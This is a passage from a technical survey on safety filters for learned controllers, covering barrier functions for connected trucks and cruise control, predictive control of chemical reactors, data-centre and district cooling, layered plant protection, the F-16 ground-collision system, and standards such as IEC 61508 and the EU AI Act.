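| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 | −1.27 | 2.22 |

Five of the nine settings kept the truck beyond the required following distance (h > 0) in every run. With the other four, the truck came closer than required by as much as 1.27 metres, but it never collided because the required distance is always at least 2 metres. The most cautious setting doubled the normal following distance to about 50 metres, which few freight operators would accept.

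The theorem predicted the best setting poorly, since the setting with the strongest guarantee, in the last row, had the largest measured breach. None of the guarantees rules out a collision. When both vehicles are stationary, an h below −2 metres means that they have collided, and the theorem allows h to fall to −3.80 metres or lower in all nine settings. The evidence that the redesign works therefore comes from 15 successful runs with one recorded manoeuvre.

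### From a test track to Interstate 75

In *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, Alan, He and colleagues (2022) tested the same model of truck on a public motorway. The paper gives the truck's maximum braking as 4 m/s², so the acceleration error in the earlier experiments was about as large as full braking.

The new system compared three acceleration commands and sent the truck the lowest. One command followed a speed profile that saved energy on hills. The other two kept a distance from the vehicle in front, one using radar and the other using radio data. Choosing the lowest value has the same form as a barrier filter for a single input, because less acceleration is always safer for a following vehicle. However, instead of the command a barrier function would give, the team used a hand-tuned cruise controller that had worked in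 earlier road tests, and they did not specify the minimum distance it guarantees.

The truck made eight to ten runs in each configuration on a loop of about 3 kilometres at a closed track in Indiana. It never reached the position of the vehicle in front while a distance-keeping controller was active. This safety test was easier to pass than the earlier one, which counted any breach of the minimum distance as a failure. The combined system used 18 percent less energy than distance keeping alone.

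The motorway run, on Interstate 75, lasted just under ten minutes. The energy-saving controller controlled the truck for most of it, and the distance-keeping controllers took over at three places. At one of them, the truck responded to an ordinary car with no radio link. Other cars also cut in, but some were travelling faster than the truck and needed no response. The radar and radio measurements of distance differed by up to 3.5 metres, and the system used whichever measurement led to the lower acceleration. The truck used 4.3 percent less energy than in a run with distance keeping alone and took six seconds longer.

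A human driver steered throughout, and on the track the team could return the pedals to the driver at any time. The energy-saving profile came from a product that Navistar, the truck's manufacturer, already sold, but the system that combined the commands was experimental. One short drive shows that the system can cope with ordinary traffic, but it provides almost no evidence of how the system would handle rare emergencies.

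None of the controllers in these truck tests was learned, but the results matter for learned policies because a late brake response would affect the filter in the same way whichever controller proposed the action.

### An action governor for a learned cruise controller

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, designed an early filter for a learned cruise controller. The researchers came from the University of Michigan and Ford. Their governor solves

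minimise ‖u − uₚ‖² subject to Ax + Bu + Ew in the safe set for every w in W,

where uₚ is the acceleration the policy proposes, w is the acceleration of the car in front and W is the assumed range of w. The matrices A, B and E describe how the distance and the speeds change over half a second.

The program computes the safe set in repeated passes, like the polytope calculation for the braking car, and treats the car in front as the disturbance. In practice, Li and colleagues stop after a large number of passes, so the set may still contain unsafe states.

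The governor works like a discrete-time barrier filter with η = 1. It allows any acceleration that keeps the next state in the safe set, so it has the same advantage as the perfect filter of Oh and colleagues. It can also handle unsafe regions made of several separate pieces. The safe actions may then form separate ranges, such as braking behind an obstacle or accelerating past it. Choosing between them requires a mixed-integer quadratic program, which can take much longer to solve than an ordinary one.

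The policy is trained with a form of Q-learning to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds. The learning program records the acceleration the policy proposed with the reward for the acceleration the governor sent, so it treats the governor as part of the environment. Li and colleagues expect this to help the policy converge, because it can try every action without breaching the safety limits.

The guarantee holds during training as well as operation, but only while the car in front accelerates or brakes at no more than 1.5 m/s². Li and colleagues took this range, which excludes emergency braking, from a standard test cycle that represents city driving.

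### A barrier reward at an intersection

*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026) uses barrier functions only during training. It simulates connected vehicles at a four-way intersection, where each vehicle must avoid the road's edges and every other vehicle. Solving a quadratic program for all these conditions at once becomes difficult as traffic grows. Instead, the learning program checks the vehicles' chosen actions against the barrier conditions and penalizes each violation. No filter corrects the actions afterwards, so the method provides no hard guarantee.

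The simulated vehicles are model-sized, with a wheelbase of 16 centimetres and a top speed of 1 m/s. Xu and Alrifaee compare their reward with two common alternatives, one that penalises short distances and one that penalises a short time to collision, calculated as if both vehicles kept their current velocities. Over 60 seconds, each policy gains one point for every vehicle that reaches its exit and loses one for every collision, with a small deduction for rough driving.

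| Reward used in training | Average score over all settings | Standard deviation between settings | Best score | Filter activation for the best policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier conditions | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 | 1.3 |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 10.0 |

The last column measures how much a barrier filter would have changed the policy's actions. This measure favours the first method, because its training used the same barrier conditions.

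The barrier reward's main advantage is easier tuning. It has one safety setting and worked well at all nine values tested, while each alternative has two settings and failed at many combinations of them. Once tuned, the time-to-collision reward performed nearly as well as the barrier reward. The averages depend on which settings the researchers chose to include.

The paper does not give collision rates, and the score is not enough to calculate them. A score of 8.5 could mean 9 exits and no collisions, or 20 exits and 11 collisions, with half a point deducted for rough driving in both cases. Separate counts of exits and collisions would have shown whether the policy was safer or only moved more vehicles through the intersection.

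The penalty may also be too weak in heavy traffic, because the program averages it over all the other vehicles. With ten vehicles, the largest penalty for driving towards one of them is 1/27, or about 0.04 per step, while driving at full speed along the planned path earns up to 0.1. A small λ causes the same problem. The policy can still learn to avoid the collision if colliding would lose it enough later reward, but the barrier penalty for that pair would not be enough by itself.

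### What the other driver may do

In an industrial plant, the equipment often limits a disturbance, as when a pipe can carry only so much water into a tank. On the road, other drivers can brake, swerve or cut in at any moment, and the physical limits on these actions are so wide that a filter that allowed for all of them would hardly let the car move. On a two-lane road, for example, no speed above zero would be safe, because an oncoming car could cross the centre line at any time. Designers therefore have to assume that other drivers stay within narrower limits, and the safety guarantee holds only while they do.

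The truck's filter allowed for braking of 10 m/s² by the vehicle in front, but the action governor allowed for only 1.5 m/s². If two cars travel at 20 m/s, the governor's target headway of 1.5 seconds puts them 30 metres apart. If the car in front then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 metres, which leaves the car behind 55 metres to stop. The governor limits braking to 3 m/s² for comfort, so the car behind needs 67 metres and hits the one in front at about 8 m/s, even if it reacts at once. A designer could reduce this risk by letting the governor exceed the comfort limit in an emergency.

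A car cutting in causes a different problem, because it can instantly put the system outside the safe set. If a car travelling at 22 m/s moves in 20 metres ahead of another at the same speed, h = D − 1.8v drops to −19.6 metres. The theorem's guarantee that h stays positive no longer applies, but the barrier condition still requires h to recover. The following car has to brake at 1.1 m/s² if α = 0.1 per second, and at 5.4 m/s² if α = 0.5, which is more than twice the comfort limit in the cruise-control study. A more cautious assumption about braking lengthens the following distance, which can lead more drivers to cut in.

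Radio links let the filter detect when the vehicle in front starts to brake, but they do not limit how hard it brakes, and they do not help with vehicles that have no radio. At the simulated intersection, every vehicle shared its state and followed a policy trained for the same task, which would not be the case in mixed traffic.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) states the assumptions about other drivers as explicit traffic rules. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it in 2017. Its rule for following another car sets the minimum distance at

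d = vr + ½pr² + (v + pr)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car and w the speed of the car in front. During its response time r, the following car may still accelerate at up to p. It then brakes at b or more, while the car in front brakes at no more than B.

If both cars travel at 22 m/s, with r = 1 second, p = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the rule requires a distance of 65 metres. Without the response time it would require 30 metres, so more than half of the distance allows for a late reaction. The cruise-control barrier of Ames and colleagues has no response-time term, and the truck experiments showed how much a delay can matter.

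RSS specifies which situations are dangerous and what a car must then do, including rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. A barrier function turns a chosen limit into a test on every action. Under RSS, a car may drive as it likes until the distance D falls to d, and must then brake at b or more once the response time has passed. A barrier filter starts restricting the car earlier and increases the braking gradually. A designer can combine the two by setting h = D − d, after checking that the brakes can satisfy the barrier condition.

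A barrier theorem guarantees that the system stays in the safe set if disturbances stay within their bounds, whereas RSS is meant to ensure that a car following its rules never *causes* a collision, although another driver may still hit it. If every driver followed the rules, there would be no collisions of the kinds they cover.

Both methods fail if the assumed limits are wrong. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the last term of the RSS formula disappears and the following car needs 95 metres instead of 65. Designing for this case would require a gap of more than four seconds at 22 m/s.

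## Industrial plants, buildings and data centres

Chemical plants and cooling systems usually approach their limits over minutes or hours, whereas a car may need full braking within a second. A safety filter for a plant therefore has time to solve a large optimisation problem, and an operator often has time to step in. Modelling the plant is the harder problem, because few plants have equations accurate enough to prove that a barrier function will keep them within their limits.

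### What is different about process control

Process control covers plants that heat, cool, mix, react or separate materials. These processes often respond late. Chilled water takes time to travel through pipes, and a laboratory may need hours to measure a product's composition. They also change with age. *Real-time Machine Learning-Based CLBF-MPC of Nonlinear Systems* (Wu, Rincon and Christofides, 2020) gives the example of a catalyst that loses activity. Their limits also interact. In a cooling network, cutting the water flow to save electricity warms every building.

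Many plants already have a *model predictive controller*. It plans ahead like a predictive safety filter, but looks for the actions that run the plant best instead of staying close to the actions a policy proposes. Chemical engineering researchers have therefore tended to put the barrier function inside this controller. The learned part is then often the model that makes the predictions, and an ordinary optimiser still chooses the actions.

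### A reactor that can run away

Wu and colleagues use a stirred tank reactor as their example. A feed containing a reactant A flows in continuously, and A turns into a product B in a reaction that releases heat. The reaction rate is proportional to

C² e^(−E/(RT)),

where C is the concentration of A, T is the temperature in kelvin, E is the activation energy and R is the gas constant.

Suppose E/R is 6,000 K and a similar reactor runs steadily at 400 K, with a cooling jacket at 350 K that removes all the heat of reaction. If the temperature rises to 410 K, the reaction releases 44 percent more heat, but the jacket removes only 20 percent more, because the reactor is now 60 K hotter than the jacket, up from 50 K. So the reactor keeps getting hotter unless the controller increases the cooling.

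If the cooling system can remove at most 1.5 times the normal heat, then above 411 K the reaction produces heat faster than full cooling can remove it, and the reactor heats up as long as the concentration stays the same. If the vessel's written limit is 430 K, the constraint set extends to 430 K but the safe set ends at 411 K. With 10 percent more of A in the tank, the safe set ends at 406 K. A full model would also account for the reaction using up the reactant, which can slow a runaway.

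### One function for stability and safety

A plant's controller has to return the process to its steady state and keep it out of the unsafe region. A *control Lyapunov-barrier function* W combines the two aims. The designer constructs a Lyapunov function and a barrier function separately, then takes their weighted average. In Wu and colleagues' definition, W must exceed a number ρ everywhere in the unsafe region, and the safe set contains the states with W ≤ ρ. Wherever the actuators cannot influence W, it must decrease on its own, except at the steady state and at any other point where its slope is zero.

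In the notation used so far, h = ρ − W, so a controller that always reduces W always increases h. Like the 2007 definition of a barrier function, this requirement is stricter than safety needs, but it suits a reactor that should return to a single operating point.

Like an obstacle between a vehicle and its target, a bounded unsafe region inside the operating range gives W stationary points away from the target, where a smooth controller can stall. Wu and Christofides (2019) treat bounded and unbounded regions separately and use discontinuous control actions for bounded ones. The designer must make the stationary points saddles so that a sudden change of action can push the process off them.

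Quartz, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2025) report in *A Converse Control Lyapunov Theorem for Joint Safety and Stability* that the conditions in the original proposal for functions like W cannot hold unless the safe set meets stringent requirements. For a closed and bounded safe set, they prove that a single smooth function can certify both safety and stability if the separate Lyapunov and barrier functions are strictly compatible, meaning that at every boundary state a single action can both reduce the Lyapunov function and increase h. Their theorem does not account for input limits, so it does not establish that a suitable W exists for a reactor with limited cooling. Wu and colleagues' definition exempts the extra stationary points, but they still assume that a suitable W and a controller within the input limits exist.

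### The function inside a predictive controller

Wu and colleagues' predictive controller minimises a cost that grows with the distance from the steady state and with the control effort. It predicts the state with a recurrent neural network, which feeds its own output back in as an input. The network's equations are linear in the action, so the usual barrier calculations still apply. The current value of W determines which further condition the controller must meet:

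- If W is above a small threshold, the chosen action must reduce W at least as fast as a known stabilising controller would.
- If W is below the threshold, the predicted state must stay below it for the whole prediction period.
- Near a saddle point, the predicted W must fall by more than an allowance for the network's error.

Because the known controller always satisfies the first condition, it gives the optimiser a fallback.

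The safety theorem applies to a plant without disturbances. It states that the optimisation always has a solution and that the process stays in the safe set and ends up close to the steady state. This invariant-set guarantee covers control actions held constant between sampling times and a small error in the neural model. The error must shrink to zero at the steady state and have a known bound throughout the operating region, and data samples alone cannot establish that bound.

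To handle disturbances, the controller retrains the network during operation. It adds up recent prediction errors, each divided by the distance from the steady state plus a small constant, and starts retraining when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the reactor is 5 kelvin above its steady state of 400 K and the network underestimates each temperature by 0.25 kelvin. Each step then adds about 0.05 to the total, so a threshold of 0.5 takes about ten steps to reach. Without feedback to offset it, the unmodelled heating could add 2.5 kelvin over those steps, about 40 percent of the distance left before the point of no return. Wu and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold near the unsafe region so that the network retrains more often. They choose the threshold from simulations, and their theorem does not cover the plant with disturbances.

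Simulations of the reactor model illustrate the method and support the design under the simulated conditions, but they provide no evidence about sensor faults, worn valves or side reactions that the model leaves out.

### When the barrier is learned too

Later work also replaced the hand-built barrier with a learned one. *Machine‐learning‐based construction of barrier functions and models for safe model predictive control* trains one network on samples from safe and unsafe operating regions to serve as the barrier function, and a second to predict the process. The method checks that the barrier network has the required safety properties. The guarantee requires the errors in both networks to be bounded and sufficiently small, and the test is again a chemical process example. *Statistical machine-learning-based predictive control using barrier functions for process operational safety* (Chen,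 Wu and Christofides, 2022) claims only that the process stays stable and safe with a certain probability.

Noisy plant data add another source of error, because a network that fits the noise can have such steep slopes that a tiny change in a measurement produces a large change in the prediction. Tan and Wu (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning Modeling for Predictive Control Using Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks*, prevent this by building the network from layers that cannot magnify a change in their input, except for the final layer, where the designer limits the magnification. They report that, with noisy training data, an ordinary network's steepest slope could be several orders of magnitude larger than the constrained network's. In their reactor simulation, predictive control worked better with the constrained network. Limiting the slope also helps with a proof from samples, but the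 designer still has to know how sharply the real process can change.

### Why a temperature limit is not a safe set

Suppose the air entering a data centre's servers must stay at or below 27 °C. With the fans turned down, the air warms by 0.4 °C a minute. When the controller calls for full cooling, it takes 5 minutes to build up at a steady rate, and the air warms by another 1 °C in that time before it stops warming. The safe set therefore ends at 26 °C, and a check that waits until 27 °C to call for full cooling would act too late.

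A filter that looks one minute ahead would let the controller turn down the fans at 26.5 °C, because it predicts 26.9 °C a minute later. It would order full cooling at the next step, but the temperature would still peak at 27.9 °C. A fixed limit of 25 °C on the measured temperature would prevent this breach if the controller ordered full cooling as soon as the air reached 25 °C. The limit works because its margin is larger than 1 °C, which an engineer can only know from the response time.

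### Google's cooling system

In 2018 Google announced that an AI system it had developed with DeepMind was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the program chose settings that met a list of safety limits. The local control system then checked them against its own limits. The program rejected actions whose predicted effects were uncertain, and operators could return to the old rule-based control at any time. The companies also kept the system to a narrower operating range than necessary. They reported average energy savings of about 30 percent.

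In 2022 DeepMind and Google described live experiments with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building systems, at two other facilities, and reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent. Both projects ran on real equipment and relied on operating limits and predicted effects. Neither published an invariant set, so the evidence that they operated safely is empirical.

### A digital twin that screens actions

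A *digital twin* is a simulation of a real plant that engineers keep up to date with sensor data. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) places one between a collection of learned policies and a data centre. At each control step, the policies propose actions and the twin simulates the results. If an action breaks a limit, the program replaces it with the nearest one in a set of permitted actions. It then picks the best candidate, which a human expert may approve, change or reject. The paper cites an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024.

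This projection does not use an invariant set. It permits any action that, together with the current state, satisfies a limit, without requiring that a safe action still exist at the next step. Zhang and colleagues prefer to screen whole policies in the twin beforehand, because projection can reduce the reward.

One case study tested learned policies on a digital twin of a real data centre. The policies set the air temperature, the fan speeds and, in one version, the chilled water temperature. The air entering the servers had to stay between 18 and 27 °C, at 30 to 60 percent relative humidity, and training penalised any breach. Compared with conventional rules, the policies used 3.08 percent less energy when they controlled only the air units and 4.09 percent less when they also controlled the chilled water. The second policy made the water colder, which increased the chillers' energy use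 but reduced the pumps' by more. Neither policy broke a limit during the evaluation.

The savings come from the simulation, although the abstract describes this as a validation on a real cooling system. The twin's average error for the plant's total power is 1.86 percent, almost half the larger saving. Some of that error may cancel because the twin simulates both the policies and the rules, but the policies choose settings that the historical data may not cover. The published accuracy figures leave out the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, the two quantities with limits. The study gives no separate result for the projection, so it provides little evidence of how well that step would protect a real room.

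### A safety layer for district cooling

A district cooling system pumps chilled water from a central station to many buildings. It can help a power grid by briefly using less power, since the buildings warm up slowly. In *District Cooling System Control for Providing Operating Reserve*, Yu, Hui and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to do this in a simulation of a 12-building system in Hengqin, China. The system had to stay below a power cap of 60 megawatts for 15 minutes while the policy divided the water among the buildings.

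Before each change of flow, a safety layer predicts the power from the new total flow and the measured temperature of the returning water. If the prediction exceeds the cap, the layer changes the flows according to

Δm(new) = (1 + μ)Δm + νm,

where m lists the present flows, Δm is the policy's proposed change, and μ and ν are zero or negative. A linear program chooses the μ and ν with the largest sum, which keeps both close to zero. Suppose the system is drawing 58 megawatts and the policy asks for 10 percent more water everywhere, which would take 63.8. Cancelling enough of the change through μ alone requires μ = −0.66, but ν = −0.066 has the same effect. The program therefore prefers ν and reduces every building's flow in proportion. The power constraint as printed applies only to the correction, but the surrounding text makes clear that it should apply to the resulting flow.

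With the layer, the system never exceeded the cap during training. A policy with only a penalty sometimes exceeded it by more than 40 megawatts during training, but met the cap once trained. The table compares both policies with a conventional proportional-integral controller in one test. The last column covers the period after the power cut, when the buildings cooled down again.

| Controller | Largest temperature deviation (°C) | Buildings more than 1 °C off | Average deviation (°C) | Highest power during recovery (MW) |
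|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.57 | 6 | 0.75 | 114 |
| Learned, with penalty | 1.18 | 2 | 0.80 | 104 |
| Learned, with safety layer | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | within the 96 MW cap |

The penalty was a weak baseline because it grew with the distance from the cap in either direction, so running 5 megawatts below the cap reduced the reward as much as running 5 megawatts above it. The policy with the safety layer also had a different reward during recovery, which favoured a gradual return to normal temperatures, so the lower peak cannot be attributed to the layer alone.

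The power figures look doubtful. The station can supply about 144 megawatts of cooling and delivers 5.5 units of cooling per unit of electricity, so its chillers would draw about 26 megawatts at full output. A cap of 60 megawatts makes sense only if the figures refer to cooling, in which case the help to the grid would be less than a fifth of what it would be if they referred to electricity.

The layer checks one step ahead and has no invariant set. This is enough for the power cap because the flow determines power almost immediately, so the cap effectively limits the action. The buildings' temperatures depend on many past actions, and only the reward protects them. When Yu and colleagues extended the power cut beyond 30 minutes, temperatures in some buildings deviated by up to 1.5 °C. They also found that the system could not hold caps below 45 megawatts, which they attribute to the minimum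 water flows.

### Reference governors for water and nuclear plants

Learned policies in industry often choose set-points, such as a target temperature, and leave the valves and fans to conventional controllers. A *reference governor* filters the set-point in the same way that a barrier filter corrects an action. If r is the requested set-point and v the one now in force, the governor applies

v(new) = v + κ(r − v), with κ between 0 and 1.

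The governor uses the largest κ for which the predicted response would always stay within the limits if the set-point were then held constant. The old set-point (κ = 0) is always available, because the governor has already checked the rest of its response. The states and set-points that pass this check therefore form an invariant set, provided the model is right and any disturbances stay within their bounds.

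Suppose a water tower's level controller overshoots each change of set-point by 20 percent, and the level is steady at 4 metres. A policy outputs a set-point of 4.9 metres, which would take the level to 5.08 metres, above its limit of 5. The governor raises the set-point only to 4.83 metres, which gives a peak of 5 metres, and raises it further as the level settles. The level controller stays unchanged, which matters in a plant where engineers have already tested and approved it.

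In 2022 Akshay Dave and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory described a reference governor for an advanced reactor with conventional controllers underneath. In simulation, it kept the plant within its assigned limits while the power fell by 40 percent. The governor used a model fitted to data, but no learned policy chose the set-points.

### What operating plants have used

At least one chemical plant has adopted a learned controller. In early 2022 a reinforcement learning program from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran part of a distillation process for 35 days at a plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials, which adopted the program for regular use in 2023. The companies' public accounts describe training in a simulator, review by experienced operators and integration with the plant's existing control system, but do not mention a barrier function or an invariant set.

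A limited search found no barrier filter in an operating chemical plant, water network, nuclear plant or data centre. The plants that ran under learned control did not use barrier methods, and the studies that used them were simulations, so the industrial record does not show whether these methods are useful. It does support learned control within conservative operating limits, with a conventional controller ready to take over.

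Conservative limits may be enough where a process warms or fills slowly and the operator can accept a wide margin. In the runaway example, a fixed limit of 405 K, with full cooling ordered as soon as the reactor reaches it, would protect the reactor as long as the concentration never rises more than 10 percent above normal. But it would rule out 410 K at the normal concentration, where the cooling is still sufficient. A barrier function that depends on both temperature and concentration would allow such temperatures when the concentration is low enough. The operator would have to decide whether the extra output justifies building and maintaining a model accurate to within a few kelvin.

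## Filters beside existing protection systems, standards and law

Most plants that could install a learned policy already have equipment that stops a dangerous process whatever the controller does. A barrier filter adds to this protection but usually cannot replace it. How much protection it adds depends on which parts it shares with the other layers, and safety standards limit how much of that an operator may count toward risk reduction.

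### The layers around a tank

Suppose the operator of the tank with the 5-metre limit gives each layer of protection its own level.

| Layer | Level (m) | Effect | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy with a barrier filter | up to 4.80 | caps the inflow | level sensor, control computer, model of the tank |
| Alarm | 4.85 | calls an operator | a working alarm and a person |
| Safety instrumented system | 4.95 | cuts the pump's power | its own float switch and relay |
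| Overflow pipe | 5.00 | carries water away | gravity |

A *safety instrumented system* is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings a process to a safe state when a reading passes a fixed threshold. Protective relays do similar work in a power grid by measuring current, voltage or frequency and opening a circuit breaker. The overflow pipe is a physical relief device, like the relief valve on a pressure vessel.

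The filter's limit has to be the lowest, or ordinary filling would keep tripping the pump. The gaps between the levels also have to allow for how fast the tank fills during a fault. In the earlier case, a partly closed valve cuts the outflow to 0.3 cubic metres a minute while the filter assumes 0.5. With α = 0.1, the level now rises towards 5.00 metres and takes 11 minutes to get from the alarm to the trip, so an operator could find the valve. If the control computer fails with the pump at full flow and the outflow normal, the same rise takes 40 seconds, and only the float switch acts in time.

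Cutting the power makes the tank safe, but tripping a power station protects the station and leaves the rest of the grid short of power. A filter could prevent such a trip by keeping the frequency away from the thresholds at which the relays act.

### What independence is worth

Suppose the policy would overfill the tank once a year. The filter fails to stop it 1 time in 10, and the float switch fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, water reaches the overflow pipe about once in 1,000 years.

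Suppose the operator saves money by connecting the safety system to the filter's level sensor, and the sensor is stuck at a low reading on 1 in 200 of those occasions. Both layers then fail together, and water reaches the pipe at least once in 200 years on average. This happens more often if the policy uses the same sensor. With the reading stuck at 4 metres, the policy keeps pumping however full the tank is, so one fault causes the overfilling and disables both layers. If the sensor sticks once in 20 years, water will reach the pipe about that often.

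A shared computer creates a similar problem. If it freezes, the pump may keep following the last command, and the filter cannot correct it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and for readings outside a reasonable range. A separate device that shuts off the pump when the heartbeat stops would protect against a freeze, but not against an attacker who controls the computer and keeps the signal going.

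A shared model is harder to notice. If an engineer copies the training simulator's equations into the filter, both contain the same wrong outflow, so simulated tests show no breach even though the real tank settles above the filter's limit. Fitting the filter's model to separate measurements from the plant reduces this risk, and the float switch avoids it because it needs no model.

### Monitor, switching rule and backup

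Run-time assurance, in which a trusted mechanism supervises an untrusted controller, includes barrier filters and an older design called Simplex. A Simplex system has a monitor, a switching rule and a trusted backup controller. For the tank with one-minute steps and a 5-metre limit, the backup can simply turn the pump off:

1. The monitor reads a level of 4.90 metres and a proposed inflow of 2.0 cubic metres a minute.
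2. It predicts a level of 5.05 metres at the next step.
3. The switching rule checks whether the backup could keep the tank safe from there. It could not, because 5.05 metres is already over the limit.
4. The switch rejects the proposal and sends the pump the backup's order, which is zero.

Every action that passes this check leads to a state from which the backup is safe, so the backup is always available at the next step.

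The designer must also decide when to return control to the policy. An *unlatched* system returns it as soon as a proposal passes the check. If the policy always proposes full flow, the tank cycles between 4.85 and 5.00 metres and the pump starts 360 times a day. A *latched* system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition holds. If that condition is a level of 4 metres, the pump starts only 60 times a day, but the tank is less full on average. A barrier filter avoids this cycling by reducing the flow gradually.

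Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to trust the backup. Engineers can verify it thoroughly beforehand, or the monitor can simulate it at every step, as Yun and colleagues' filter does with its learned manoeuvre. In the second design, the monitor also stores the latest manoeuvre that worked, so the system can follow it if a new simulation fails.

With either kind of backup, an operator can retrain the policy without verifying the safety mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the main controller. In the example with independent layers, a retrained policy that tried to overfill the tank ten times a year would send water to the overflow pipe once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000 years.

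### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since autumn 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

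In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots.

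According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

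To avoid false alarms, the designers needed to know when pilots themselves would pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and recovered when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. The designers then set the criterion that a recovery is nuisance-free if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground.

Auto GCAS has worked in emergencies on operational aircraft, which is strong evidence for the architecture but weaker evidence for barrier filters on learned policies. This is because the system supervises a human pilot, switches to one well-tested manoeuvre, and avoids a stationary hazard, the ground. A plant with a simple shutdown procedure resembles this case more than a grid does.

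### What safety standards ask beyond a proof

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It requires a company to identify the hazards, decide how much each risk must fall, and show that the safety system achieves that reduction. It also covers testing, independent assessment and later changes to the system.

The hazard analysis can reveal dangers that the proof leaves out. A barrier function for the tank's upper limit does not cover a tank that runs dry or a pump that overheats against a closed valve. Each needs its own limit or another form of protection.

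The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, failures must stay below 1 in 10 occasions at SIL 1, 1 in 100 at SIL 2, and so on to 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Hobbs and colleagues give a reliability of 98 percent for Auto GCAS. If this means it works 98 of every 100 times a pilot needs it, the figure falls within SIL 1.

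A barrier theorem does not give the filter's failure rate, which depends on how often the theorem's assumptions do not hold. If a faulty sensor, a worn pump or a wrong model defeats the filter 1 in every 50 times it is needed, the filter reaches SIL 1 at best, even if the proof is complete.

The standard also uses a different scale for a filter that corrects the policy every few minutes, because it rates frequently used functions by dangerous failures per hour. On this scale, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, and SIL 2 requires fewer than one in 114 years.

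Testing alone can rarely show that a system meets the higher safety integrity levels (SILs). About 300 trials without a failure would support a SIL 2 claim for a rarely used function with 95 percent confidence, but SIL 4 would take about 30,000. Showing that a system meets commercial aviation's limit for the most serious failures, one in a billion flight hours, would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore calculate failure rates from component data and test the installed system periodically.

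For software, IEC 61508 relies on how developers specify, write and check the code. It recommends formal methods at the higher safety integrity levels (SILs), so a barrier proof can be part of the evidence. But a proof about the tank's equations does not rule out a programming error. An assessor can easily check the cap q ≤ 0.5 + 10αh, which takes one line of code, but a quadratic-program solver or a neural h takes far more work to check. From SIL 2 upwards, the standard advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults.

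IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. It requires companies to consider independence and common causes of failure when they count layers of protection. If a control system does not meet the standard's requirements for safety systems, the company may credit it with reducing a risk by a factor of at most 10. This limit would apply to a barrier filter in the plant's control computer even if its proof were flawless. To claim a larger reduction, the company would have to build the filter as a safety instrumented system. In the tank example, the filter's failure rate of 1 in 10 already corresponds to the maximum factor of 10.

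### Standards for AI and for aircraft

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI used to design safety functions. A filter around a learned policy fits the second case if its barrier function h is derived by hand. If h is a neural network, the filter belongs to the first case and also needs evidence about the network. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, which its successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, aims to add.

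ASTM F3269 addresses run-time assurance directly. The first version, from 2017, described a Simplex-style architecture for unmanned aircraft, with trusted monitoring and recovery functions around a complex function that developers cannot verify by the usual methods. Hobbs and colleagues write that the second version allows other kinds of filter, which would include barrier filters. Of the standards discussed here, F3269 comes closest to covering barrier filters, but it was written for aircraft and gives no method for proving that a particular h is valid.

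The architecture also allows several recovery functions, and these can conflict, as the barrier conditions for the tank and the sump can. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. One system that Hobbs and colleagues describe deals with the most critical danger first, so it would avoid the ground even if that meant crossing the airspace boundary.

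### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes certain uses of AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers of these systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An operator who retrains a policy would have to judge whether the retraining is a significant change.

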